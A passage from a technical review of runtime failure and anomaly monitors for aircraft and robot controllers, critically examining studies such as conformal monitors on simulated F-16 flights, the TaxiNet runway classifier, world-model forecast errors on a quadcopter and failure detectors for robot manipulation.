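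The aircraft has no faults. Flights differ only in their starting conditions, such as airspeed, attitude, rotation rates and altitude, so these conditions determine whether a flight is unsafe. The forecaster, trained on 1,520 flights, is an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to the GRU in RIQN. It receives only the altitudes recorded so far and makes its forecast 2.3 seconds into the flight.

Conformal calibration then gives a margin for how much the forecast may overestimate the lowest altitude. In 96 of 100 test flights, the overestimate was within this margin, close to the target of 95%. The monitor clears a flight if the lowest forecast altitude exceeds the 750-metre limit by more than the margin, and no cleared flight went below the limit. However, a monitor that never cleared any flight would achieve the same result, and Lindemann and colleagues do not report a false warning rate.

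The 95% figure applies to all flights together, so it is not the probability that a cleared flight is safe. If the monitor cleared only ten flights in a hundred, five of those ten could go too low without breaking the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest failure probability at which a flight would still pass, which would give the operator a number instead of a yes or no. With their 5,680 calibration flights, the smallest probability the method could certify is about one in 5,700.

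The other method, which sets a separate error limit for each future step, also never classified an unsafe test flight as safe, but its estimates of the remaining altitude were more pessimistic. However, it shows when in the next two seconds the aircraft might break the altitude limit, which could help a backup system choose how to respond. Each test covers only one moment in the manoeuvre, so a monitor that issued a new forecast at every step would need calibration for all steps together.

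In the same paper, the learned controllers drive a simulated car. One controller imitates expert driving, and the other uses a safety function learned from expert demonstrations. The monitor forecasts whether the car will stray too far from the centre of its lane in a long left turn. For both controllers, the overestimate stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 test runs. In one run with the imitation controller, the car left the permitted part of the lane after the monitor had cleared the run.

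Zhao and colleagues use the F-16 again in their extension to changed conditions, but only as a "simple academic example". They simulate one flight and produce all the others by adding fresh noise to its altitude at each step. The forecast looks five steps ahead, and the target is 80%. Over 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the margin that allows for a change in the noise reached the target, while the original margin did not. The underlying flight never changes, so the experiment confirms the statistics but does not test altered dynamics. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), a later paper on changed conditions, also uses the F-16 with a conventional hybrid controller as its running example. None of these three F-16 examples involves a learned controller.

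### A quarter of a second for a test pilot

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact dynamics are still uncertain. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that signals when the pilot should abandon a manoeuvre.

The simulated experiments use a linear model of an aircraft's sideways motion, supplied by members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. The state consists of sideslip (the angle between the nose and the direction of travel), roll rate and yaw rate. A conventional feedback controller turns the pilot's inputs into rudder and aileron movements. The pilot is a script that holds the rudder input one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Each simulated flight uses newly drawn values for the aircraft's parameters, and a flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the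 strength of gravity. The anomalies therefore come from unfavourable parameters rather than a fault during the flight.

At each step, 0.05 seconds apart, the monitor works as follows:

1. It combines the last three sets of readings, 18 numbers in all, and forecasts the readings 0.25 seconds ahead. The forecaster is a linear formula fitted by least squares to safe flights.
2. It compares this forecast with forecasts from earlier simulated flights. The score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
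3. It converts the score into a risk figure between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when this figure reaches the miss rate that the user has accepted.

Feldman and colleagues calibrate the alarm with 50 unsafe flights. They score each one as if it were new, comparing it with the other 49 and with the safe flights. For a miss rate of 10%, the alarm threshold is the 46th lowest of the 50 scores, so only the four highest-scoring flights would not trigger an alarm. The method cannot guarantee a miss rate below one in 51, or about 2%, without more unsafe flights.

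This is the reverse of the usual method, which calibrates on normal runs. It limits the share of unsafe flights that get no warning at least 0.25 seconds before failure, but it doesn't limit the number of false alarms, which depends on the quality of the forecast and the score. The guarantee covers only aircraft whose parameters are like a new random draw from the simulated range.

Feldman and colleagues trained the monitor on ten datasets and tested it on 500 flights. Its miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and it raised fewer false alarms than a version that applied the nearest-neighbour score directly to recent readings. A simpler monitor, which checked whether the forecast sideways acceleration exceeded its limit, did at least as well. It also worked better than checking the current acceleration, which is direct evidence that forecasting helps. The nearest-neighbour score would be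 more useful where no simple formula defines an unsafe state, such as when engineers can judge the load on the airframe only through a slow calculation after the flight.

The forecaster was trained only on safe flights but remained accurate on the unsafe flight shown in the paper. The safe flights cover many different aircraft, and three successive readings give some information about which kind is flying. A forecaster trained on a single healthy aircraft would have neither advantage. The linear simulation is also easier to forecast than real flight, especially near a stall, where small changes in angle can have large effects.

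A quarter of a second is very little warning for a human pilot, who needs about that long just to react to a signal. The aircraft then needs time to respond. The result is therefore a better guide to what an automatic system could do with the warning than to what a pilot could do. A pilot would probably need a horizon several times longer, and the experiment does not show how many false alarms that would cause.

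### Predicting that a taxiing aircraft will leave the runway

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) monitor a partly learned controller in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*. A simulated Cessna 208B taxis along a runway in X-Plane at five metres a second. A neural network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

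The monitor classifies the current image as safe or as one from which the aircraft will leave the runway, without using a forecasting model. Gupta and colleagues do the forecasting beforehand, in the simulator. They lay a grid of about a million positions and headings over the runway, render the camera image for each one and record the steering command that TaxiNet's estimate produces. They then use these commands to calculate which starting states lead off the runway within eight seconds.

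They repeated this for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, then took 20,000 images from each to train the classifier. The failures arise from the network's own mistakes, such as taking another runway marking for the centreline. Nobody has to list these mistakes or label the images by hand, but the labels apply only to this version of TaxiNet, because different images may lead to failure after retraining.

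The tests used a time of day absent from the training data and included two new airports. The table gives the range across two cloud conditions.

| Airport | In training data | Unsafe images detected | All images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses Lake | Yes | 91.5–92.2% | 95.9–97.0% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 95.9–97.4% | 98.0–98.2% |
| Eielson, Alaska | Yes | 93.2–93.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Newark | No | 94.2–96.3% | 96.3–96.7% |
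| San Francisco | No | 90.3–90.6% | 89.7–90.6% |

Gupta and colleagues do not give a false alarm rate, but the San Francisco figures imply one. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe images, weighted by how common each kind is. It was about the same as the accuracy on unsafe images, so the accuracy on safe images must have been similar, which means the classifier flagged roughly one safe image in ten.

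Most of the classifier's mistakes were near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where almost identical images can lead to different outcomes. It also did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which confused TaxiNet but did not appear in the classifier's training images. A classifier trained on known failures does not need anyone to describe them, but it may miss a new kind of failure.

### The case against prediction error and ensembles

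Gupta and colleagues argue that a monitor should predict the outcome for the whole aircraft rather than the error of one component. To support this, they marked the images on which TaxiNet's estimate of the aircraft's state was most wrong and compared them with the images that led the aircraft off the runway, and the two sets differed considerably. From some states, TaxiNet made a large error but the aircraft stayed on the runway, while from others a small error grew into a failure as the aircraft kept steering by TaxiNet's estimates. Raising the error threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 did not remove the mismatch.

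"Prediction error" here means the difference between TaxiNet's estimate and the true state at the same moment. A forecasting monitor measures a different error, and Gupta and colleagues did not test such a monitor. Their argument still partly applies, because a large forecast error can also be harmless. A forecasting monitor would also have trouble when TaxiNet mistakes a runway marking for the centreline. The estimate might jump when the mistake begins, but the aircraft would then follow the wrong line and its position estimates would change much as they do in normal taxiing.

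Ensembles also performed poorly. Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights and flagged images on which their estimates disagreed. All five made similar mistakes with high confidence in some unsafe states, and their estimates disagreed near the middle of the tested range even though the aircraft was safe. Haider and colleagues similarly found that disagreement between PEDM's forecasting networks detected faults no better than chance.

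### Slowing down after an alarm

In the taxiing study, the fallback controller slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image, so a long run of flagged images eventually brings it to a stop. The normal controller resumes when the classifier accepts an image again.

Slowing down helps partly because TaxiNet's steering command sets the aircraft's turn rate regardless of its speed, so the same command corrects a slower aircraft's path in a shorter distance. A slower aircraft also has more time to reach a position that gives the network a better view of the runway.

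In one test on the Moses Lake runway, this fallback reduced the share of starting states that led to failure from 25.75% to 18.24%. About seven in ten of the original failures remained, probably in part because the fallback acts slowly. The system processed 25 images a second with the monitor running, down from 33 without it. At 25 images a second, a stop from five metres a second takes 20 seconds and 50 metres of runway, but the failure calculation covers only eight seconds. If Gupta and colleagues kept the eight-second limit for the comparison, the fallback may also have delayed some failures rather than prevented them, because an aircraft that leaves the runway after nine seconds would count as safe.

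With a gentle fallback, a single false alarm slows the aircraft by only 0.01 m/s, so the system can tolerate many more false alarms than a system that stops the aircraft or calls a person. Harder braking might prevent more failures, but each false alarm would slow the aircraft more.

### A learned controller as the backup

A project sponsored by DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory uses the opposite arrangement, in which a conventional autopilot flies and a learned controller takes over in an emergency. *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)* (Robertson and Manghwani, 2022) describes the system and its demonstration on a simulated quadcopter in the Gazebo robot simulator. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, flies the quadcopter and copes with small disturbances, but a strong gust on one side can tip the quadcopter into a position from which it cannot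 recover.

To train the monitor, Robertson and Manghwani suddenly tilted the quadcopter by different amounts, in winds of up to four metres a second, and recorded whether ArduPilot recovered or crashed. They then trained a small neural network to predict a crash from six motion-sensor readings, three of acceleration and three of rotation rate. Like the taxiing classifier, the network predicts the outcome directly, without forecasting the readings in between.

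The network classified between 91.4% and 93.2% of readings correctly, depending on the wind. In the windless data, 57% of readings came from flights that crashed, so always predicting a crash would have been 57% accurate. The network's accuracy on new flights may be lower, because Robertson and Manghwani divided individual readings at random between training and testing, which probably put readings from the same fall in both sets.

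When the monitor predicts a crash, a switch overrides ArduPilot's commands and hands control to the learned recovery controller. This controller learned by trial and error over several weeks, starting with tilts just beyond those ArduPilot can handle and moving on to more severe ones. It can recover even from a completely inverted position, though the quadcopter loses a lot of height. It also learned to fly stably upside down by reversing the rotors. This can be better close to the ground, because the quadcopter can climb before turning upright.

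Robertson and Manghwani report successful recoveries but no recovery rate, so it is unknown how often the complete system would prevent a crash. An error rate of 7 to 9% per reading could also make the switch change controllers repeatedly. Every change carries some risk because ArduPilot receives no signal that the switch is ignoring its commands. When it regains control, it may react violently to movements it did not cause. The project ended before the team finished its experiments on transferring the recovery controller from a simple simulator to a more realistic one.

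### World-model forecasts on a real quadcopter

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, published by Domberg and Schildbach in 2025, gives the clearest example of a forecasting monitor on a learned flight controller. They used DreamerV3, a training method whose world model forecasts observations and rewards, and kept the world model running after training.

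At every step, the model forecasts the next 16 steps. It also predicts the controller's actions, so the forecast does not depend on the commands the controller later sends. Once the 16 steps have passed, the monitor averages the absolute forecast errors over them. This averaging makes the score respond gradually, because the first score completed after a fault begins includes only one affected step. A sudden large error can still stand out, but a smaller one may take up to 16 steps to have its full effect.

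Domberg and Schildbach first tried the method on simulated robots. They increased gravity by 50% halfway through a run of Walker, a two-legged robot. The robot fell to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up, and the observation error increased with each fall. The reward error also rose clearly, because the robot could no longer keep its usual posture and speed.

In another test, a robot arm was holding a ball when the elbow joint suddenly began to turn three times as far for the same command. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had reached about 1.5 before the fault, while the arm was picking up the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would therefore have raised a false alarm during the pick-up. Comparing each score with the usual score at that stage of the task, as Mittag and colleagues do, might avoid this.

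The method also worked with images. Domberg and Schildbach trained a LunarLander controller that received only images, then pushed the craft sideways. The forecast images showed the craft continuing its descent, while the real images showed it moving to the right. Subtracting one from the other produced a map of the unexpected movement.

For the flight test, the quadcopter flew between the corners of a one-metre square. The trained controller set roll, pitch, yaw and throttle, and the monitor forecast position, velocity, acceleration and rotation rate. In the PyFlyt simulator, a sudden push raised the forecast error from below 0.25 to more than 0.5. In the real flight, Domberg and Schildbach hit the quadcopter with a broomstick, and the error again peaked clearly, then fell back once the quadcopter regained its balance.

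Even before the blow, the forecast error was larger and fluctuated more in the real flight than in the simulated one. The forecasts of vertical speed were wrong throughout because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one. A monitor trained in simulation would therefore need a threshold set from real flights. Large forecast errors also helped Domberg and Schildbach identify reversed coordinate axes and sensor delays while they were moving the controller to the real quadcopter.

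The broomstick test is evidence that the approach can work in flight, but it covers only one kind of disturbance. Domberg and Schildbach report no detection rate, false alarm rate or alarm threshold, and do not compare the monitor with a simpler one. A blow from a broomstick produces a sudden acceleration, which an accelerometer might detect without a forecast. A weaker motor or a chipped propeller would be a better test. In some of Domberg and Schildbach's other experiments, the overall error did not stand out from the noise, although the errors of individual measurements often did. They suggest monitoring those measurements separately or in small groups.

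The reward error was less informative in flight than on the walking robot. It rose slightly after the push in simulation and fell slightly after the real blow, depending on how far the quadcopter was from its next corner. An operator cannot tell from either error whether the disturbance is dangerous.

### Twenty-two flights with failed actuators

The most detailed results from real flights come from a model aeroplane flown by a conventional autopilot. *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) tests a monitor on 22 flights of this aeroplane, which had a two-metre wingspan. The researchers used the autopilot's software to disable the engine or jam one or more control surfaces in flight. A safety pilot on the ground could take over at any time, which restored all the controls.

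The monitor learns its model during the flight and needs no earlier recordings. It predicts the next reading of four signals, which are based on roll, pitch and the differences between their commanded and measured values. Each prediction uses the commands and measurements of the previous second in a linear formula that the monitor updates about 25 times a second. Once the formula has settled, which takes at least eight seconds, the monitor raises an alarm if a prediction error exceeds 4.5 standard deviations.

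| Failure | Flights | Average detection time | Longest detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudder | 3 | 0.21 s | 0.25 s |
| Elevator | 2 | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Engine | 7 | 2.28 s | 3.37 s |
| Ailerons | 4 | 3.31 s | 5.60 s |
| Rudder and ailerons | 1 | 3.48 s | 3.48 s |

The monitor gave the correct result on 19 of the 22 flights, or 86%. It missed two failures and raised false alarms on two flights; one flight had both errors. The average detection time was 2.02 seconds.

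The differences between failures fit the theory that some faults appear only when the controller uses the faulty part. A rudder that jams fully to one side pushes the aircraft off course at once, but ailerons that jam in the central position have little effect until the autopilot tries to roll. The aircraft's response may also cause delay, since an aircraft slows down only gradually after losing engine power.

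The two false alarms occurred in 1,735 seconds of flight, a rate of about four an hour. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, checking four signals 25 times a second with this threshold would give about one false alarm in that time. Two is therefore unsurprising, but the rate would be too high for a system that lands the aircraft after every alarm. The flights averaged only 79 seconds, so the 86% accuracy per flight would not apply to hour-long flights.

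A model that learns in flight adapts to harmless changes, such as a heavier load, that would confuse a monitor trained on earlier flights. But it can also adapt to a slow fault and gradually come to treat the faulty behaviour as normal. Keipour and colleagues therefore designed their monitor for sudden failures and warn that it may miss gradual ones. The monitor also assumes that nothing fails during the first few seconds, while the model is still settling.

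### A larger set of faulty flights

The 22 flights became part of *ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019), a public dataset of 47 flights of the same aeroplane, with 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes after a failure. Its abstract lists 23 engine failures and 24 flights with other faults, but its detailed table shows that ten of those 24 had no fault, so only 14 flights have a jammed control surface. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which introduces another drone dataset, repeats the figure of 24 and describes ALFA as the most commonly used dataset of its kind.

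ALFA's fault labels update about five times a second, so the recorded start of a failure can be up to 0.2 seconds late. That delay is about as long as the average detection time for a jammed rudder in the earlier study, and it makes differences of a tenth of a second between monitors meaningless. The dataset has no sensor faults, and it leaves out failures from which the safety pilot could not have recovered. It also has no gradual failures, so it is unsuitable for testing whether long horizons help to detect slow drift.

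Researchers still use ALFA, though not always to test monitors that learn only from normal flights. *TGTV* (2026) trains a detector on 46 of the flights, including the labelled failures, and gives it four seconds of readings at a time. Results from such a detector show how well it recognises failures like those in its training data. They are not comparable with results from a forecasting monitor trained without failures, which would have to learn from little more than an hour of normal flight.

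None of these studies tests RIDAD. The closest evidence comes from Danesh and Fern's tests of RIQN on simulated F-16 autopilot tasks, which covered only sensor faults. A test on real flights could use ALFA's normal recordings to train RIDAD, but it would measure how well RIDAD monitors a conventional autopilot. Testing RIDAD on a learned controller would require new flights, including enough normal ones to measure the false alarm rate.

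## Experiments on robot manipulation

Most of the aircraft monitors use a handful of readings, but a robot arm that packs boxes or plugs in cables depends mainly on its cameras. RIQN uses one network per feature, so it would need 150,528 networks to cover every value in a 224 by 224 colour image. Pixel changes are also a poor measure of whether something has gone wrong, because a passing shadow changes thousands of pixels while a peg that misses its hole by a millimetre changes very few.

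Monitors for manipulation therefore forecast in a compressed space. An encoder, often a large network trained on general images or video, turns each picture into a shorter list of numbers called a latent state. A world model then learns to predict later latent states from earlier ones and the robot's actions. The compression removes much of the shadow and texture, but it can also remove millimetre-scale changes that matter to the task, which the monitor then cannot detect.

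### Sampling futures before the robot acts

*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass et al., 2023) gives the clearest example of a warning based on a forecast. The forecast depends on actions that the controller has not yet chosen. The monitor gets these actions by running the controller inside a world model, which is possible because the two share a latent space. The controller proposes an action, the world model samples the next latent state, and they alternate in this way for ten steps. The monitor repeats this process to get 200 possible futures.

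The monitor then measures how far the forecast states lie, on average, from the nearest states in human demonstrations, and requests human help if the distance is too large. Otherwise, a second network estimates how likely each forecast future is to end in failure. The monitor marks the current step as risky when the average estimate exceeds 0.6, and requests help once five of the last ten steps are risky.

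These rules reduce false alarms but shorten the warning time. The fifth risky step comes at least four steps after the first, which is nearly half the horizon. Averaging also hides unlikely failures. If one future in five ends in certain failure and the rest are safe, the average risk is only 0.2.

The failure network can learn without real failures. During the first round, a person watches the robot throughout and takes over when it seems about to fail. Liu and colleagues label the states just before each takeover as failures, then retrain the whole system after every round. The table gives the success rates in the third round. Every task uses a Franka arm. ThriftyDAgger is an earlier method that requests help when several controllers disagree or a learned risk estimate is high.

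| Task | Setting | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly | Simulation | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading | Simulation | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods | Real robot | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly | Real robot | 82.9% | 70.0% |

These rates measure the robot and the person together, not the monitor alone. The fully supervised first round may also have given the controller better training data.

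A more direct test compared the monitors' alarms with the moments when a watching person took over. The overlap is the number of steps that both the monitor and the person marked, divided by the number that at least one marked. It ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for Liu and colleagues' monitor and never exceeded 0.20 for three older methods. Alarms and takeovers were still 24 to 89 steps apart on average, far more than the ten-step horizon.

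ThriftyDAgger's risk values also drifted as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms early and missed failures towards the end.

Using both checks worked better than using either alone. But Liu and colleagues did not try the checks on the current state without a forecast, so it is unclear how much looking ten steps ahead contributed.

### Three scores from a world model

Three studies use a world model's forecasts to detect failures in different ways. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho et al., 2026) monitors a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. Its main score is the spread of the forecast, which should be narrow in familiar situations and wide in unfamiliar ones. It also tests forecast error as a score. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) feeds the sequence of forecasts into another network, which estimates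 whether the run will end in failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) measures how poorly the observed image fits the forecast distribution.

| | Ward and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Forecast uncertainty, or forecast error | Learned failure estimate | Fit between image and forecast distribution |
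| Horizon | 1 step | Next block of planned actions | 4 steps |
| History | Fixed window of past steps | 8 frames, plus earlier forecasts | 4 steps |
| Failures in training | No | Yes | No |
| Threshold set from | 7 normal runs | Successful runs, varying over time | 19 successful runs per task |
| Speed | Over 9 scores a second | 0.18 seconds per score | Fastest alarms after 0.07 seconds |
| Simulation | Pushing a block | Three sets of long tasks | Two surgical tasks |
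| Hardware | Two-armed robot under remote control | Two types of robot arm | Two surgical tasks |

Huang and colleagues' score and Ward and colleagues' forecast error are the only forecast checks, because they compare a forecast with what happened. Forecast uncertainty is available before the next image arrives, but it shows only that the situation is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues' score is a forecast warning, because it is computed from actions the controller has planned but not yet carried out.

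### Tracing an image back to noise

Huang and colleagues compress each image to 2,048 numbers and forecast the latent state four steps ahead without feeding forecasts back into the model. They use flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples of the future state. For each training example, they draw a noise vector x₀, take the recorded future state x₁, and pick a random point on the straight line between them. The network learns to output the direction x₁ − x₀ at that point. To make a forecast, they start from new noise and follow the directions the network outputs.

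To score an actual image, the monitor follows the directions backwards to find the noise vector that would have produced the image. The score is the squared length of that vector.

Suppose the forecast for the gripper's height is a bell curve with a mean of 50 millimetres and a standard deviation of 2. A noise value e produces a height of 50 + 2e, so an actual height of 56 corresponds to a noise value of 3 and scores 9. If the standard deviation were 6, the same height would correspond to a noise value of 1 and score 1, although the forecast error is 6 millimetres in both cases. The score therefore accounts for how predictable the moment was, unlike RIQN's mean distance.

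The anomaly score can still fail when the forecast has two peaks. In one dimension, the paths from noise to forecast cannot cross. If half the futures lie near 2 and half near 8, noise values below zero therefore lead to values near 2, and those above zero to values near 8. An impossible reading of 5 traces back to a noise value near zero, so it gets the lowest possible anomaly score. It is unclear how often this happens in 2,048 dimensions.

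### Conflicting results on forecast uncertainty

In the data centre, the usual failure was a dropped cable. Forecast uncertainty classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, and forecast error 87.9%. The existing method logpZO, which scores how unusual each observation is without forecasting, reached 89.3%. Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better than error because a forecast can match the outcome by luck even when the situation is unfamiliar.

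The test is too small to rank the three methods. Each test set contained seven normal runs and nine failures, so one run counts for about six percentage points, and the methods differ by less than that. A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, so the runs did not involve a learned controller. In simulation, where a learned controller pushed a T-shaped block, uncertainty scores generally rose when the friction or the block's colour changed. Ward and colleagues show the spread of these scores but give no detection rates.

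Huang and colleagues' larger test gave the opposite result. They recorded learned controllers on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks with a real surgical robot (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt). The 320 failed runs cover 20 kinds of failure. The false alarm rate is the share of 80 successful runs with at least one alarm.

| Score, using the wrist camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
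|---|---|---|
| Fit to the forecast distribution | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Forecast error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Forecast uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The first, fourth and fifth rows use the same world model, so the difference comes from the scoring. Poorly chosen thresholds can't explain it either. When Huang and colleagues picked thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on each task, forecast error still detected only 29.1% of failures and uncertainty only 6.9%.

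This experiment differs from the cable experiment because Ward and colleagues' model outputs its spread directly, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated the spread from 16 samples of a different kind of model. Engineers should therefore test each model's uncertainty on known faults before relying on it.

The 95.6% figure also depends on the camera and the kind of failure. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method detected 46.2% of failures. With the wrist camera, it detected 98.7% of the failures Huang and colleagues caused deliberately and 87.8% of those the controllers produced by themselves, and the 87.8% figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

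A forecasting monitor can also miss a run that was abnormal from the start. When the needle began in an unfamiliar place, the fixed-camera monitor flagged only 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO flagged 19. Huang and colleagues suggest that an abnormal history weakens the score because the forecast starts from the abnormal state. Counting an alarm from either method increased the fixed camera's detection rate to 64.1% without adding false alarms.

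### What commands and longer horizons add

Giving the monitor the robot's commands raised detection by 12 percentage points on average, but by much more for two faults. When the wrist camera froze during shunt insertion, each repeated frame looked normal, and the monitor detected nine of ten failures with the commands and two without. When Huang and colleagues changed how far the robot moved for a given command, a fault much like the worn elevator, the monitor detected all 20 failures with the commands and 11 without. The average benefit in Mittag and colleagues' simulated systems was far smaller.

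Huang and colleagues also varied the forecast horizon. Versions with very short horizons detected fewer failures, perhaps because departures from normal motion take time to build up. The table gives the average delay on 145 failures that every version detected.

| Horizon in steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in seconds | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Increasing the horizon from one step to eight delayed the alarm by 0.07 seconds. The systems ran at roughly six to ten steps a second, so if each extra step of horizon had delayed the alarm by a step, the increase would have added at least 0.7 seconds. This supports the argument that a check with a horizon of Δ does not have to wait Δ steps, at least for a model that forecasts the endpoint directly.

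The delay averaged 0.98 seconds across all the failures the main version detected. It was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens and 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar place.

### Failure labels on long tasks

Foresight is meant for tasks with several stages, where whether an image shows a failure can depend on what came before. For example, a cup on the table is normal before the robot lifts it but a sign of failure afterwards. A frozen encoder from V-JEPA 2, a video world model, processes the images, and a predictor forecasts the latent state that the controller's next block of actions should produce. The failure network takes all the forecasts so far as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues train it with one label per run, success or failure, which they apply to every step of the run.

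The next table compares AUROC on three simulated benchmarks, with the average length of a successful run in brackets. SAFE learns from the controller's internal activity. RND and FAIL-Detect score how unusual the observations or planned actions are. Gauge is what Zhang and colleagues call the world-model monitor from *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026). They trained it on successful runs only.

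| Detector | Failures in training | LIBERO-Long (253 steps) | ManiSkill-Long (1,484 steps) | BEHAVIOR-1K (8,557 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SAFE | Yes | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RND | No | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| FAIL-Detect | No | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Gauge | No | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

Failure labels made almost no difference on the shortest tasks, but on the longest, the two detectors that used them ranked first and second. A monitor trained only on successful runs cannot learn which deviations matter, and many harmless ones occur over 8,000 steps. However, Zhang and colleagues needed about 200 failed runs for the four longest tasks.

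Run length may explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues score each run by its highest value, so if failed runs continue to a time limit while successful ones stop early, a score that simply rises with time would separate the two well. Foresight could learn such a score, because its network receives the position in the run and most of the late steps in its training data would then carry the failure label. A baseline that uses only elapsed time would show how much this matters.

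The tests on real arms are less open to this objection, since most of those runs had nearly the same length. Foresight scored between 0.79 and 0.93 with four learned controllers and ranked first with three, though each combination of controller and task had only about 40 runs. A version that judged each forecast separately scored between 0.50 and 0.59, so the method needs the history of forecasts.

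Foresight does not always work well on a controller it was not trained on. When trained on runs of π0.5, a large general-purpose controller, it scored 0.94 on runs of ACT, a smaller one, but when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5, it scored 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 recovers from mistakes that ACT does not. If π0.5 misses the toy lion, it may pick up the banana and then return for the lion, and a detector trained only on ACT may classify this as a failure.

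### Thresholds set from too few runs

All three 2026 studies use conformal calibration, which guarantees a limit on false alarms if new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method violates this assumption. They use one score per run because readings within a run depend on one another, but new runs can still differ from the calibration runs if the operator, hardware or surroundings change.

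The share of normal runs that passed did not always match the 85% target. Three of the scores passed 87% to 88% of normal runs, but a measure of how smoothly the robot moved passed 65%, and a score of random numbers passed 55%. Ward and colleagues blame the small number of runs, which could make the calibration and test sets differ. However, they split the same 14 runs at random 32 times, which should largely average out such differences, so even a useless score should have come close to the target. The shortfall may therefore come from how they computed the thresholds.

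Foresight's guarantee has different weaknesses. On LIBERO-Long and ManiSkill-Long, Zhang and colleagues set the false alarm limit to 2%, which requires at least 49 successful calibration runs. Their data split leaves about 25 on LIBERO-Long and 10 on ManiSkill-Long, enough to support limits no lower than about 4% and 9%. The forecasting model was also trained on the calibration runs, so it may forecast them more accurately than new runs. Zhang and colleagues also chose the limit that gave the best balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Foresight's balanced accuracy was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78 on the three benchmarks, but they do not report the false alarm rates separately.

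Huang and colleagues followed the method most closely. For each task, they used 19 successful runs of the controller, the minimum for a 5% limit on false alarms, and set the threshold at the highest score. The main model raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs. The average was 4.7% over four trainings from different starting weights, including the main model, so at least one of the others exceeded 5%. This can happen with so few calibration runs. Calibrating on the human demonstrations would have broken exchangeability, because the controllers' own successful runs had median scores 2 to 8% lower than the demonstrations.

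### Anomalies that do no harm

Robots can often do their job in unfamiliar conditions. In one test of Sentinel in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, two mobile robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and the controller succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured how much the scene differed from earlier successful runs raised an alarm on every success. Sentinel's detector, which checks for contradictions between successive action plans, raised no alarm on 93% of the successes and caught 99% of the failures.

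Failures also occur without any anomaly. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a controller for placing an object in a bowl succeeded in 14 of 25 normal attempts. When the researchers covered the camera, shook the bowl or turned it upside down, the controller succeeded in 12 of 25. A perfect anomaly detector would not have flagged the 11 failures in normal conditions. Adding detection and recovery movements raised the count to 15 of 25, although false alarms triggered some of the recoveries. With so few attempts, none of these differences is reliable.

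*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a system that tries to filter out harmless anomalies. FIDeL detects anomalies without forecasting. It compares small patches of the current image with images from the same stage of earlier demonstrations, and flags the current image if too many patches differ. A vision-language model then receives the current image, the matching demonstration image, a map of the suspicious areas and a description of the task, and classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure. For example, it should classify someone walking past in the background as harmless and a spilled cup as a failure.

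On a soldering task with a learned controller, Rolland and colleagues first counted every anomaly as something to detect. When they counted only failures, the share of acceptable images that the detector did not flag fell by 23 percentage points, because it had been flagging harmless changes. With the filter, FIDeL detected 85.8% of failure images and did not flag 74.8% of the others. This is a real improvement, but a system that stops the robot at each alarm cannot flag a quarter of acceptable images.

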